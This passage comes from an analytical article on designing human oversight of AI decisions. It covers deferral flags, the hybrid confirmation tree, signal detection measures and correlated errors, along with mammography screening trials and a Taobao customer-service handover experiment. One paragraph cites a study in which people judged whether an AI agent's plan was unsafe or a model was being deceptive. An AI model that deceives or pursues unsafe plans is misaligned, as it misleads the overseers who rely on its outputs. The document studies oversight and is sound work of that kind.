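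Xu and colleagues also tried flagging parts of a case. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller tasks, answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to people, and then combined the answers. The final answers to all 17 low-confidence deception items in the test were wrong. In one conversation, a tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this case into ten tasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none of them was to judge whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. No confidence threshold could have fixed this, because the question that needed a person was not among the tasks.

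No published experiment appears to compare free deferral with flag-restricted deferral to a second human. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan files, the flag had to catch at least 36 per cent of the officer's errors to do better than free deferral if she doubted too much, and 79 per cent if she was discerning. The camera-trap flag caught about 14 per cent of the AI's errors, and Xu and colleagues' flag about 26 per cent. Both figures would rise if the flags marked more cases, and neither measures how many of an officer's errors a flag would catch. Still, they suggest that a bank should measure that share before it stops her from passing on unflagged files.

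## Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

A flag can also be based on disagreement between the AI system and the first person rather than on the AI's confidence, so no confidence score is needed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person makes the final judgement.

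At the bank, the loan officer would read the self-employed applicant's file and record "grant" or "reject" without seeing the AI's recommendation. If she chose "grant" and the AI recommended rejection, the file would go to her colleague. This automatic referral would also change her job. She would no longer review the AI's output, and she couldn't send her colleague a file that worried her if her own hesitant answer matched the AI's.

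When the choice is between yes and no, this procedure is equivalent to a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only if the first disagrees with the AI. The final answer therefore differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with it.

### Two accuracy formulas

Let h be a person's chance of being right and m the AI's. Suppose that both people are equally accurate and that all three judges err independently, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The tree then reaches the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

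accuracy of the tree = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh.

The alternative is a single person who sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Berger and colleagues assume that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. When the AI contradicts her, she switches to its answer with probability HR if the AI is right and FAR if it is wrong:

accuracy of the advised person = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)m × HR.

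Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. Across their datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted 34 per cent of correct opposing advice and 20 per cent of wrong opposing advice. With those rates, the formulas give:

| First person and AI | Share of all cases | Tree ends up right | Advised person ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
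| Person right, AI wrong | 14% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| *Total* | *100%* | *82.6%* | *75.4%* |

Under the tree, a second person is needed in 38 per cent of cases (the two middle rows combined) and gets 70 per cent of them right. When the advised person settles her own disagreements with the AI, she gets 51 per cent right, about what chance would give.

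The tree is more accurate than the advised person only on cases the AI gets right, where the tree is right 91 per cent of the time and the advised person 80.2 per cent. On cases the AI gets wrong, the tree is right 49 per cent of the time and the advised person 56 per cent, because the tree corrects the AI only if both people reject its answer. An organisation that uses human oversight mainly to catch AI errors would therefore catch fewer of them with the tree, even though its overall accuracy would rise.

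The AI alone would be right on 80 per cent of cases, so the tree improves on it by 2.6 points. By the formula, the tree beats the AI alone only while the AI's accuracy, m, is below h²/(h² + (1 − h)²), and above that limit the tree is less accurate than the AI alone. The limit is about 84 per cent when people are right 70 per cent of the time, and about 94 per cent when they are right 80 per cent of the time.

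### Hit rates and false alarms

HR stands for hit rate and FAR for false alarm rate. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study oversight, with errors in the AI's output as the thing to detect. Berger and colleagues instead treat correct opposing advice as the thing to detect, so a hit is following opposing advice that is right, and a false alarm is following opposing advice that is wrong.

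Two further quantities follow from these rates. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and bias, written c, measures a general reluctance to take advice:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that someone follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means that she tends to reject advice whatever its quality. Rates of 34 and 20 per cent give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so the advised person in the example is poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to follow either.

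These problems need different remedies. If the bank made her more willing to take advice but no better at judging it, her accuracy could reach at most 80.4 per cent. To get there, she would have to follow 93 per cent of the right advice that contradicted her and 85 per cent of the wrong. That would recover 5 of the 7.2 points by which she trails the tree, but she would be accepting nearly everything the AI recommended. If she still followed only 20 per cent of the wrong advice, she would have to follow 64 per cent of the right advice to match the tree. Her d′ would then be 1.2, almost three times its current value.

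The balance between the two problems varied across the datasets. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent, so people could have matched the tree just by taking more advice. In classifying book reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People's bias was already close to neutral in that task, and they could have matched the tree only with much better discrimination.

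Berger and colleagues report that their model correctly identified the more accurate arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons. However, they estimated the hit and false alarm rates from the same data they tested the model on. The result therefore shows that the formulas describe those data well, but it is weaker evidence that the formulas would predict a new case.

### The reanalysis of ten datasets

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten published datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions seen during colonoscopies, judging online reviews, spotting deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every ordered pair of people who had judged it without AI help, added the AI's answer, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They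 then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.73 to 5.27. In four datasets, the interval for the gain included zero.

It required a second person in 20 per cent of cases for expert endoscopists, the lowest share, and 49 per cent for the hotel reviews, the highest. (The paper's results section gives the lowest share as 22 per cent, but the table in its supplement gives 20.) The average was 34 per cent, so a gain of 4.45 points means about 13 errors avoided per hundred calls to a second person. That is close to the bank's threshold of 12.5, but it doesn't account for what the calls cost.

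As in the worked example, the tree did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time on average. If the AI were right on only half the cases, losses of that size would outweigh the gains.

The difference arose when the first person and the AI disagreed. In about 21 per cent of cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of these, whereas advised people adopted its answer in only 34 per cent. In another 13 per cent of cases, the AI was wrong and the first person right. The second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47 per cent of these, whereas advised people did so in 80 per cent.

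Disagreement thus flags the first person's errors fairly well. These averages imply that she was wrong in about 31 per cent of cases and that the rule passed on two-thirds of those errors, or 21 per cent of all cases. But they also imply that the second person settled about 62 per cent of all disagreements correctly, the same share as a rule that always sided with the AI. Averaged over the ten datasets, the tree appears to have been about as accurate as the AI alone, though it did better in some and worse in others.

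In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting, with less favourable results. The tree was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even though they had set the AI's cut-off between yes and no at the level that suited the tree best.

The companion paper's results are a good reason to use the tree where an organisation already asks several people to judge each case. The tree beat a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. In the worked example, a majority vote of three would be right 78.4 per cent of the time. It would need 2.42 judgements per case on average, because the third person votes only if the first two differ, while the tree needs 1.38.

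The main reason to use the tree rather than the AI alone is therefore that at least one person reaches every final answer without seeing the AI's, which an organisation may want for legal or ethical reasons. If only accuracy mattered, under the deferral rule it would often be better to take the AI's answer, which doesn't take up a second person's time.

### Which person should go second

The second person's accuracy matters only when the first person and the AI disagree. In the worked example, each extra percentage point of accuracy in these cases adds 0.38 points to the tree's overall accuracy, and the tree matches the advised person's accuracy if the second person is right in 51 per cent of them.

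Berger and colleagues took the five studies where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, and sorted those people into low, middle and high performers by their unaided accuracy. When the second person was a high performer, the tree beat advice by 17 points for a low-performing first person, 9.7 for a middle one and 5.6 for a high one. When the second person was a low performer, the tree did worse than advice by 1 to 3.3 points.

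The obvious arrangement for the bank is to have junior officers judge first and send cases where they disagree with the AI to a senior officer. The measured gains are probably too large, because the researchers ranked people on the same judgements they then put into the tree, so some of the high performers had been lucky on those cases. In one of the skin cancer studies, each clinician had judged only 15 images.

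### Advice that comes with an explanation

If advised people fail because they can't tell good advice from bad, an explanation of the AI's answer might help them. Four of the ten datasets included conditions with explanations, such as highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with these conditions 16 times and report that it did better in 11 comparisons, equally well in 2 and worse in 3.

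That score overstates the tree's advantage. Its three largest wins all came from the hotel-review study, in conditions where people saw highlighted words or example reviews but never the AI's answer. Without them, the tree has eight wins, two ties and three losses. The criterion for a win was also lenient, requiring only a better than even chance that the tree's lead exceeded one percentage point. The 95 per cent interval included zero in all eight remaining wins except the one from the study of dermatologists.

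All three losses came from the hotel-review study too:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Tree's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | −6.0 points | −9.3 to −2.5 |
| A heatmap of influential words | −4.1 points | −7.3 to −0.8 |
| Example reviews | −1.2 points | −4.1 to +2.1 |

People in this study were barely better than chance without help, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. By the formula, the tree would be right on only about 70 per cent of such reviews, because it sends half of them to someone who does little better than guess.

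The first row is the most useful for designing oversight. On the same task, the tree was 6.6 points more accurate than plain advice but 6.0 points less accurate than advice shown with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Since the tree's accuracy was the same in both comparisons, people who saw that statement must have been more than 12 points more accurate than those who received plain advice. Adding a sentence about the AI's track record takes far less work than adding a second reviewer. It may help less where people and the AI are about equally accurate, since they then gain less by following the AI more often.

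### Pairs who never worked together

Each "second" judgement in these datasets came from someone working through an ordinary set of cases, unaware that another person and an AI had disagreed. The method's one real strength is that it measures the second person's accuracy on the disputed cases themselves.

It can't measure how people would behave inside a working tree. The loan officer might read less carefully if she knew that a colleague would settle disputes, as people did when they thought a partner was monitoring the same system. Her colleague would receive only disputed files, which might make him more careful, just as the camera-trap participants did slightly better when they knew the AI had deferred. He might also tire of these files, or learn that disputes are usually settled in the AI's favour and start guessing which answer was the AI's. In a real bank he could ask the officer for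 her reasons, which might help him, but his judgement would no longer be independent.

The comparison with advised people also has weaknesses. In three of the datasets, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This may have made them less likely to accept the AI's advice, right or wrong, than an overseer who sees the recommendation first, like the loan officer in the ordinary arrangement.

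For four datasets, different people had judged cases with and without advice, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing an answer. They estimated how often people took the advice from the difference between the groups. Where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the researchers set this rate to zero, although there was no disagreement to resolve. This probably makes people look more resistant to advice than they were. The 34 and 20 per cent figures depend on these estimates, but the overall accuracy figures do not.

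The researchers also had to count some "unsure" answers as errors. In the headline study, ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 65 per cent of the true headlines, and this scoring lowered its accuracy to 52 per cent. A working system could instead send such cases straight to a second person.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

The second person never sees a case on which the first person and the AI are both wrong. In the worked example, these are 6 per cent of all cases, or about a third of the tree's errors. That figure depends on people and AI erring independently, which the data contradict. The shares that Berger and colleagues report imply that the first person and the AI were both wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 7. Some of the excess could come from averaging easy datasets with hard ones, but in the companion paper,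 Berger and colleagues found that each of their six datasets had more agreement than accuracy alone would explain.

Suppose that people are still right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, but that they are both wrong in 10 per cent of cases instead of 6. People are then right on 75 per cent of the cases the AI gets right and only 50 per cent of those it gets wrong. If the same is true of the second person, and people's errors are otherwise independent, the results change as follows:

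| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to a second person | 38% | 30% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Accuracy of the tree | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy of the advised person | 75.4% | 74.8% |

This modest overlap in errors eliminates the tree's advantage over the AI alone, although the tree still beats the advised person by about 5 points. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of such overlap, divides two judges' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With shared errors, the person and the AI agree in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent expected by chance, so kappa is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21.

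The two people may also make the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets in the companion paper, people's answers overlapped more with other people's than with the AI's. The more two people's mistakes overlap, the more often they will outvote an AI that is right.

Shared errors are even more common in some of the tasks where people most want human oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, was right on 65.3 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. If the committee had been the first judge in a tree, and had given the same wrong answer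 as Sonnet whenever both were wrong, about 31 per cent of the agreed answers would have been wrong. Where a task allowed more than two answers, some of their wrong answers would have differed and so counted as disagreements.

Shi and colleagues also provide the best support for keeping the first judgement separate from the AI's. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time without AI help, but only 20.6 per cent of the time when they saw Sonnet's three most likely answers. The comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but in a tree, a drop like this would mean that far fewer of the AI's errors led to a disagreement. Replacing a person with another AI model would probably not help either, because the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model and 0.60 for the two models tested.

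Results from medical diagnosis are more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people often knew the diagnosis when the AI failed, and adding one AI model to a group of people made the group substantially more accurate. Two judges who are both wrong may also be less likely to choose the same diagnosis when there are many possibilities.

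Shared errors matter even for someone who combines the two judgements mathematically. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, considered a forecaster who doesn't know exactly how good an AI is. If its errors are unrelated or opposed to her own, and its forecasts have at least some minimum link with the truth, she can always use them in a way that is guaranteed to improve hers on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when

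γ < δ × (the share of variation in her own forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If δ is 0.5 and 40 per cent of the variation in her forecasts is noise, γ has to be below 0.2. The better she is, the harder the condition is to meet. In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models did tend to go in the same direction. Asking the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

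People may also become too confident when they see that an AI agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as correlation neglect, which means treating agreement between two overlapping sources as independent confirmation. The tree has the same flaw, because it closes every case on which the first two judges agree, however much they have in common.

An organisation can reduce the most harmful shared errors by changing the AI's cut-off. Suppose a general practitioner and an AI both judge photographs of moles, and the AI flags a mole as suspicious only when the probability of melanoma is above 50 per cent. If the practitioner thinks a melanoma is harmless and the AI puts its probability at 20 per cent, they agree and the patient goes home. If the cut-off is 5 per cent instead, they disagree and a dermatologist looks at the photograph. The lower cut-off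 also leads to more referrals of harmless moles.

If the AI gives every mole the same label, the two doctors' judgments alone decide each case. If it calls every mole suspicious, a patient goes home without a removal only when both doctors think the mole is harmless. If it calls none suspicious, removal requires both doctors to find the mole suspicious, much like the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match.

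Changing the cut-off does not help catch a melanoma that the AI gives a probability of 1 per cent. To find out how often the AI rates a melanoma that low, the clinic would have to send the dermatologist a random sample of the cases on which the practitioner and the AI agreed.

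## Second readers and escalation in working systems

Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid confirmation tree on judgements that people had already made for other purposes. Breast cancer screening programmes, by contrast, routinely settle disagreements between readers, and some now use AI to decide which mammograms get a second reader. Researchers can also follow the screened women for years and count the cancers that everyone missed.

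### Double reading and arbitration

Double reading is standard practice in European breast screening. Two radiologists each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case is deferred to someone else, who settles it. The second reading is not itself a deferral, because every mammogram gets one and the first reader's opinion still counts.

Countries organise that step differently. The English programme sends disputed cases to arbitration. In Germany, if either reader finds a case suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference.

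Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS breast screening programme*, studied 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014. They included only women whose two readers had worked independently. Adding together their figures for first and later screens gives:

| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer |
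|---|---|---|
| Both chose recall | 12,667 | 3,251 (25.7%) |
| One chose recall | 14,262 | 680 (4.8%) |
| Neither chose recall | 374,753 | 2,925 (0.8%) |

The last column includes cancers that doctors found at that screen, before the next one, or at the next one, normally three years later.

The readers disagreed about 3.6 per cent of the women. The programme recalled 15,979 women, so if it recalled every woman whom both readers had chosen for recall, it recalled 23 per cent of those they disagreed about. Recalling all the disputed women would have added about 10,950 recalls and might have led to earlier diagnosis of up to about 390 cancers, or one for every 28 extra recalls. The cancer figure assumes that whenever both readers chose recall for a woman with cancer, doctors found the cancer at that screen. Arbitration therefore spares many women unnecessary tests, but arbitrators also dismiss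 some correct suspicions.

When an AI system replaces one of the readers of a mammogram, the rule for disputed cases has a large effect on how many women are recalled. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that this replacement left cancer detection almost unchanged on average, while its effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90 per cent rise. The outliers were studies in which women were recalled whenever either the AI or the radiologist found the mammogram suspicious.

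Neither reader chose recall for 2,925 of the women with cancer, more than four times the number in the disputed group. Many of those tumours were probably invisible or not yet there, but any that were visible never reached arbitration. The hybrid confirmation tree also fails to escalate errors that both initial decision-makers make. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that addressed this problem by adding an AI system as a third reader. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

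### A risk score that sets the number of readers

Double reading assigns two readers to every mammogram, whether it is obviously normal or difficult to interpret. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a less labor-intensive arrangement at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

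In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored up to 9, and two read the 7.2 per cent that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score while they read. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but the radiologists were instructed to display these marks only at the end of their reading. They were also instructed to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1 per cent, unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

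MASAI combined automatic referral with deferral at the reader's discretion. The score determined which mammograms got a second reading, and any reader could also send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it and decided together.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screen. The interval cancer counts in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

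| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 (3.8%) | 1,958 (3.7%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
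| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The reduction is in readings, not hours, and a consensus meeting probably takes longer than a routine reading. The number of meetings hardly changed, although about 92 per cent of the women in the AI group had only one reader, so there could be no disagreement between readers in those cases. Hernström and colleagues give only the total number of meetings, so it is unclear how many came from a single reader's doubts and how many from disagreements over high-risk mammograms.

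The trial mainly tested whether the new arrangement would miss more cancers. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The arrangement passed narrowly, because the top of that interval was just below the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

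The rise in sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, is statistically significant but harder to interpret. During screening and follow-up, the AI group had 420 diagnosed cancers and the control group had 355. Random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start, so most of the 65 extra cancers probably had counterparts in the control group that had not yet been diagnosed, or never would be. If the AI group had had as many diagnosed cancers per woman as the control group, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77 per cent, roughly halfway between the two reported figures.

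Some of the 76 additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women. Of these 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The number of low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

The trial compared two whole screening procedures, so its results can't show how much the second reader contributed. Radiologists in the AI group also had the risk score, the marks on the image and the instruction about the highest scores. To isolate the second reader's contribution, researchers would have to randomly assign high-scoring mammograms to one reader or two. The trial still gives good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop the second reader for most women if the remaining reader has AI support.

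### An alert when the radiologist finds nothing

The German PRAIM study kept two readers for every mammogram and used AI mainly to prompt them to reconsider. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). For each mammogram, the radiologists chose between their usual viewing software and a viewer with AI support. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one reader used the AI viewer.

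The AI viewer tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had an alert, called the safety net, for mammograms the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a mammogram without further help. If she marked it unsuspicious, the alert showed her where the AI had found something, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion. If she accepted it, her changed assessment was enough to send the case to a consensus conference.

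The equivalent at the bank would be to let the loan officer finish her own assessment, warn her only if the AI strongly disagreed, and leave her free to refer any file.

In the AI group, the alerts had the following results:

| | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw an alert after marking it unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 |
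| Programme then recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48 per cent of the alerts. About one in five of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 19 of all consensus conferences in the AI group. The alerts therefore picked out cases that were well worth passing on. Eisemann and colleagues may go too far in saying that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. A second radiologist also read each mammogram, and any that she found suspicious would have gone to a conference anyway.

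The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to judge. Some rejections spared healthy women further tests, but others may have left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out which were which.

Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms to consensus conferences although the AI had tagged them as normal. These cases led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI had closed all normal-tagged cases without a human reading, radiologists would have had 57 per cent fewer mammograms to read. Compared with the control group, recalls would have been 15 per cent lower and cancer detection still about 17 per cent higher.

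However, the calculation includes only the cancers that somebody found. It would leave out any tumour that the AI and both readers missed, so calling full automation safe would also require counting the interval cancers among mammograms tagged as normal.

### When radiologists choose which cases get AI support

In MASAI, neither the women nor the radiologists chose which mammograms went into the AI group. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. In PRAIM, the radiologists chose for themselves, and their habits distorted the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to get through the normal-tagged mammograms quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together, and partly because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other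 during consensus conferences.

The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to mammograms that could about equally well have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The adjustment had a large effect:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
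| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6 per cent higher in the AI group, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.7 to 30.8. The adjustment also changed the figure for recalls from 16 per cent above the control group to 2.5 per cent below it, so the finding that AI support did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment.

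This kind of adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. Among mammograms without a normal tag, the AI rated 3.7 per cent highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3 per cent in the control group, so the groups differed slightly even within this category, though adjusting for who read each mammogram may have removed some of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. It found a difference of 0.8 per cent, which is reassuring, but the interval, from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, was wide enough to include a bias more than half the size of the main result.

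PRAIM was broader than MASAI. It covered 119 radiologists and equipment from five manufacturers, while MASAI had 16 radiologists and one manufacturer. It also showed how people use an AI tool when its use is voluntary. A laboratory study that gave every participant the same screen could not have shown that radiologists would switch software partway through their work.

Both studies found more cancers with AI support, and MASAI is the better evidence that the support caused the increase. Averaging their results into one estimate of a second reader's value would be a mistake, because MASAI removed most second readings and PRAIM removed none. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a pooled result for MASAI and two other prospective studies but advises readers not to use it, because the studies addressed different questions.

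### Taking over a conversation from an AI

A radiologist who receives a disputed mammogram sees the same image as the first reader, but a person who takes over from an AI in customer service also inherits what it has already said to the customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on such handovers at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba.

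In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI system that answered certain standard requests, and handled all other chats. The experiment ran for 17 days after a two-week baseline period. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8 per cent were of the kind the AI could handle.

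In this AI-to-human chain, one algorithm monitored chats for requests beyond the AI's abilities, and another monitored them for signs that the customer was frustrated. If either detected a problem, the system automatically handed the chat to the worker supervising it. The worker could also step in unprompted. In both cases, the worker was then fully responsible for finishing the chat.

Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, the overall effects of introducing the AI are the most reliable part of the study. In the chats the AI could handle, average duration fell by about 15 per cent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the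 rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant, so their conclusion that the AI had little effect on repeat contacts is somewhat too favourable to the AI.

The AI also affected chats it did not handle. Workers who supervised it spent less time away from their own chats, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. The gain was small, but these chats made up 94 per cent of the total, so it offset the lower ratings for the AI's chats. Across all chats, ratings showed no significant change and duration fell by about 3 per cent. An experiment limited to the AI's chats would have missed the gain in the workers' own chats.

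### What each kind of handover did

Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that control workers had handled from the start. They treat the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the durations below are exact conversions:

| Who or what started the handover | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
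|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | +21% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Algorithm, frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker, unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | no significant change | −0.86 |

Workers took over 65 per cent of the chats, and the AI finished the rest alone. (The system dates from 2024, and a newer one might finish more.) When the request was simply too hard for the AI, the handover took extra time, but the customer ended up about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. The durations measure how long the chat lasted, not how long the worker spent on it, so they do not show how much working time the handovers took.

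Handovers from frustrated customers had the worst results but were fairly rare. Weighted by share of chats, the conversations that nobody took over account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings. Customers in those conversations did not come back more often about the same issue, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the AI communicated. Neither algorithm was designed to detect that, and the worker would have had little reason to step in if an unhappy customer stayed polite.

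Wang and colleagues conclude that timing largely explains the differences between handovers. The algorithm usually detected frustration late in a chat, when the customer was already annoyed, whereas workers who stepped in unprompted did so much earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because Alibaba randomly assigned only workers to the AI, and the type of handover depended on how each chat went.

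The researchers matched chats on the subject of the request, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the customer's and worker's histories. But a customer who starts calmly may have a problem that will make him angry, and nothing recorded at the start would reveal it. If he does become angry, his chat with the AI goes into the "frustrated" category, while the matched control chat comes from a customer who also started calmly and may well have stayed calm. Some of the 0.93-point difference therefore reflects which customers became angry, rather than the effect of the AI or the handover.

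The same problem can make other categories look too good. Chats without a handover went smoothly enough not to trigger one, while their matched controls may include some that became difficult. Workers may also have stepped in mainly where they thought they could help. A better test of timing would randomly vary how readily the algorithm hands over a chat, so that similar customers reach a person at different points in the chat.

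Workers who took over a chat with a frustrated customer sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other handovers. A language model rated their messages as less proactive but equally empathetic. Wang and colleagues attribute this to discouragement, because workers may think such chats are beyond saving. But workers also have less to ask after a late handover, since the customer has already explained the problem.

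Pay may also explain some of the improvement in ratings for the chats the AI could not handle. Alibaba paid workers for each chat, and Wang and colleagues describe a quality bonus only for these chats. A worker with several chats open would then have had a financial reason to give these more attention, and might also have been less willing to rescue a difficult chat that had started with the AI.

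### Over-reliance by individual overseers

These studies capture consequences that laboratory experiments rarely measure, such as cancers that appear two years later and effects on a worker's other tasks. But most of them have no record of what each person would have decided without the AI, so we can't tell how often a radiologist accepted a wrong score or rejected a right one.

In MASAI, radiologists had instructions to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 39 per cent of these women, so they evidently did not follow the AI blindly on those cases. But the designers did want the scores to influence the readers. They hoped low scores would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and high scores would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. A radiologist who relaxed when she saw a low score was doing what the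 designers intended, and the trial's totals include any cancers she missed as a result.

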